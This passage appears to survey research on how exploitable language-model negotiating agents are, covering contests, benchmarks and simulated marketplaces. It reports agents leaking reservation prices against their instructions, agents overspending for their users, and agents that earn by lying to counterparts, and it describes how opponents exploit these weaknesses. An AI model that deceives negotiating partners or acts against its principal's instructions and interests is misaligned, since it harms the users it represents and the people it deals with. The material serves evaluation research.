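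The tester has to set these values before play begins. If the tester inferred them afterwards from the deals an agent accepted, every concession would look like a preference, so no agent would seem exploitable.

Softmax's *negotiation games*, a contest for language-model agents, shows one way to meet these requirements. Two agents divide a pool of items. Each agent has its own private value for every item, and the whole pool is worth 10 points to each. They take turns for up to ten moves, either offering an exact division or accepting the other's latest offer. If they run out of turns, both score zero. Agents can attach short messages, but only formal offers are binding, so scoring avoids the common problem of deciding whether a price mentioned in conversation was a real offer.

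The contest changes the pairings and values in every match and hides the agents' identities. This makes the ranking fairer but prevents opponents from studying a particular agent, so the results probably understate how much a well-informed opponent could gain.

An agent with private values can reveal them by mistake. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that sellers based on several small OpenAI models often disclosed their reservation price (the lowest they would accept) early in the negotiation, against their instructions. A self-interested buyer can then offer just above that price, which puts the seller in the position of the soft agent. A tester can detect this weakness by checking whether an opponent earns more when it can read the agent's messages than when it sees only the offers.

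### Negotiation contests and simulated markets

Contests between language models measure how much opponents win from a model without being specially trained to exploit it. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* covers more than 5,000 negotiation games and over 30 models. More capable models created more total value together, and stronger models also took more from weaker ones. Differences in ability affected the results less in treaty bargaining than in dividing items or setting a shared budget. Giving models more time to reason did not reliably improve their results.

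A person who switches to a better negotiating agent may therefore gain partly at someone else's expense. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) describes a similar inequality in simulated consumer deals, where some agents got much better prices for their users than other agents did. Some agents also overspent or agreed to unreasonable deals, so a consumer or merchant could lose money even without a skilled opponent.

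*PieArena* (2026) tests models on negotiation cases from business-school courses. Its ranking method uses the size of each payoff, unlike Elo. The benchmark also scores deception, numerical accuracy and reliability in closing deals separately, because models with similar earnings can behave quite differently. For example, an agent that earns well by lying may be hard to exploit, but others may not want to deal with it again.

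Unlike in two-player games, agents in simulated marketplaces must also choose whom to deal with. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), some agents shop on behalf of customers and others sell on behalf of businesses such as restaurants. The shopping agents search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive proposals and pay. Under ideal search conditions, the best models came close to the highest possible total welfare, but results became much worse as the market grew.

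All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as high quality. A business could exploit the habit by answering before its competitors, without lying or bargaining hard. The customer may pay a reasonable price and still lose by missing a better restaurant, so a test that looked only at the final negotiation would not detect the loss. To measure the loss, a tester could let one business choose when to reply, train it for profit, and compare what customers get with what the best available offer would have given them.
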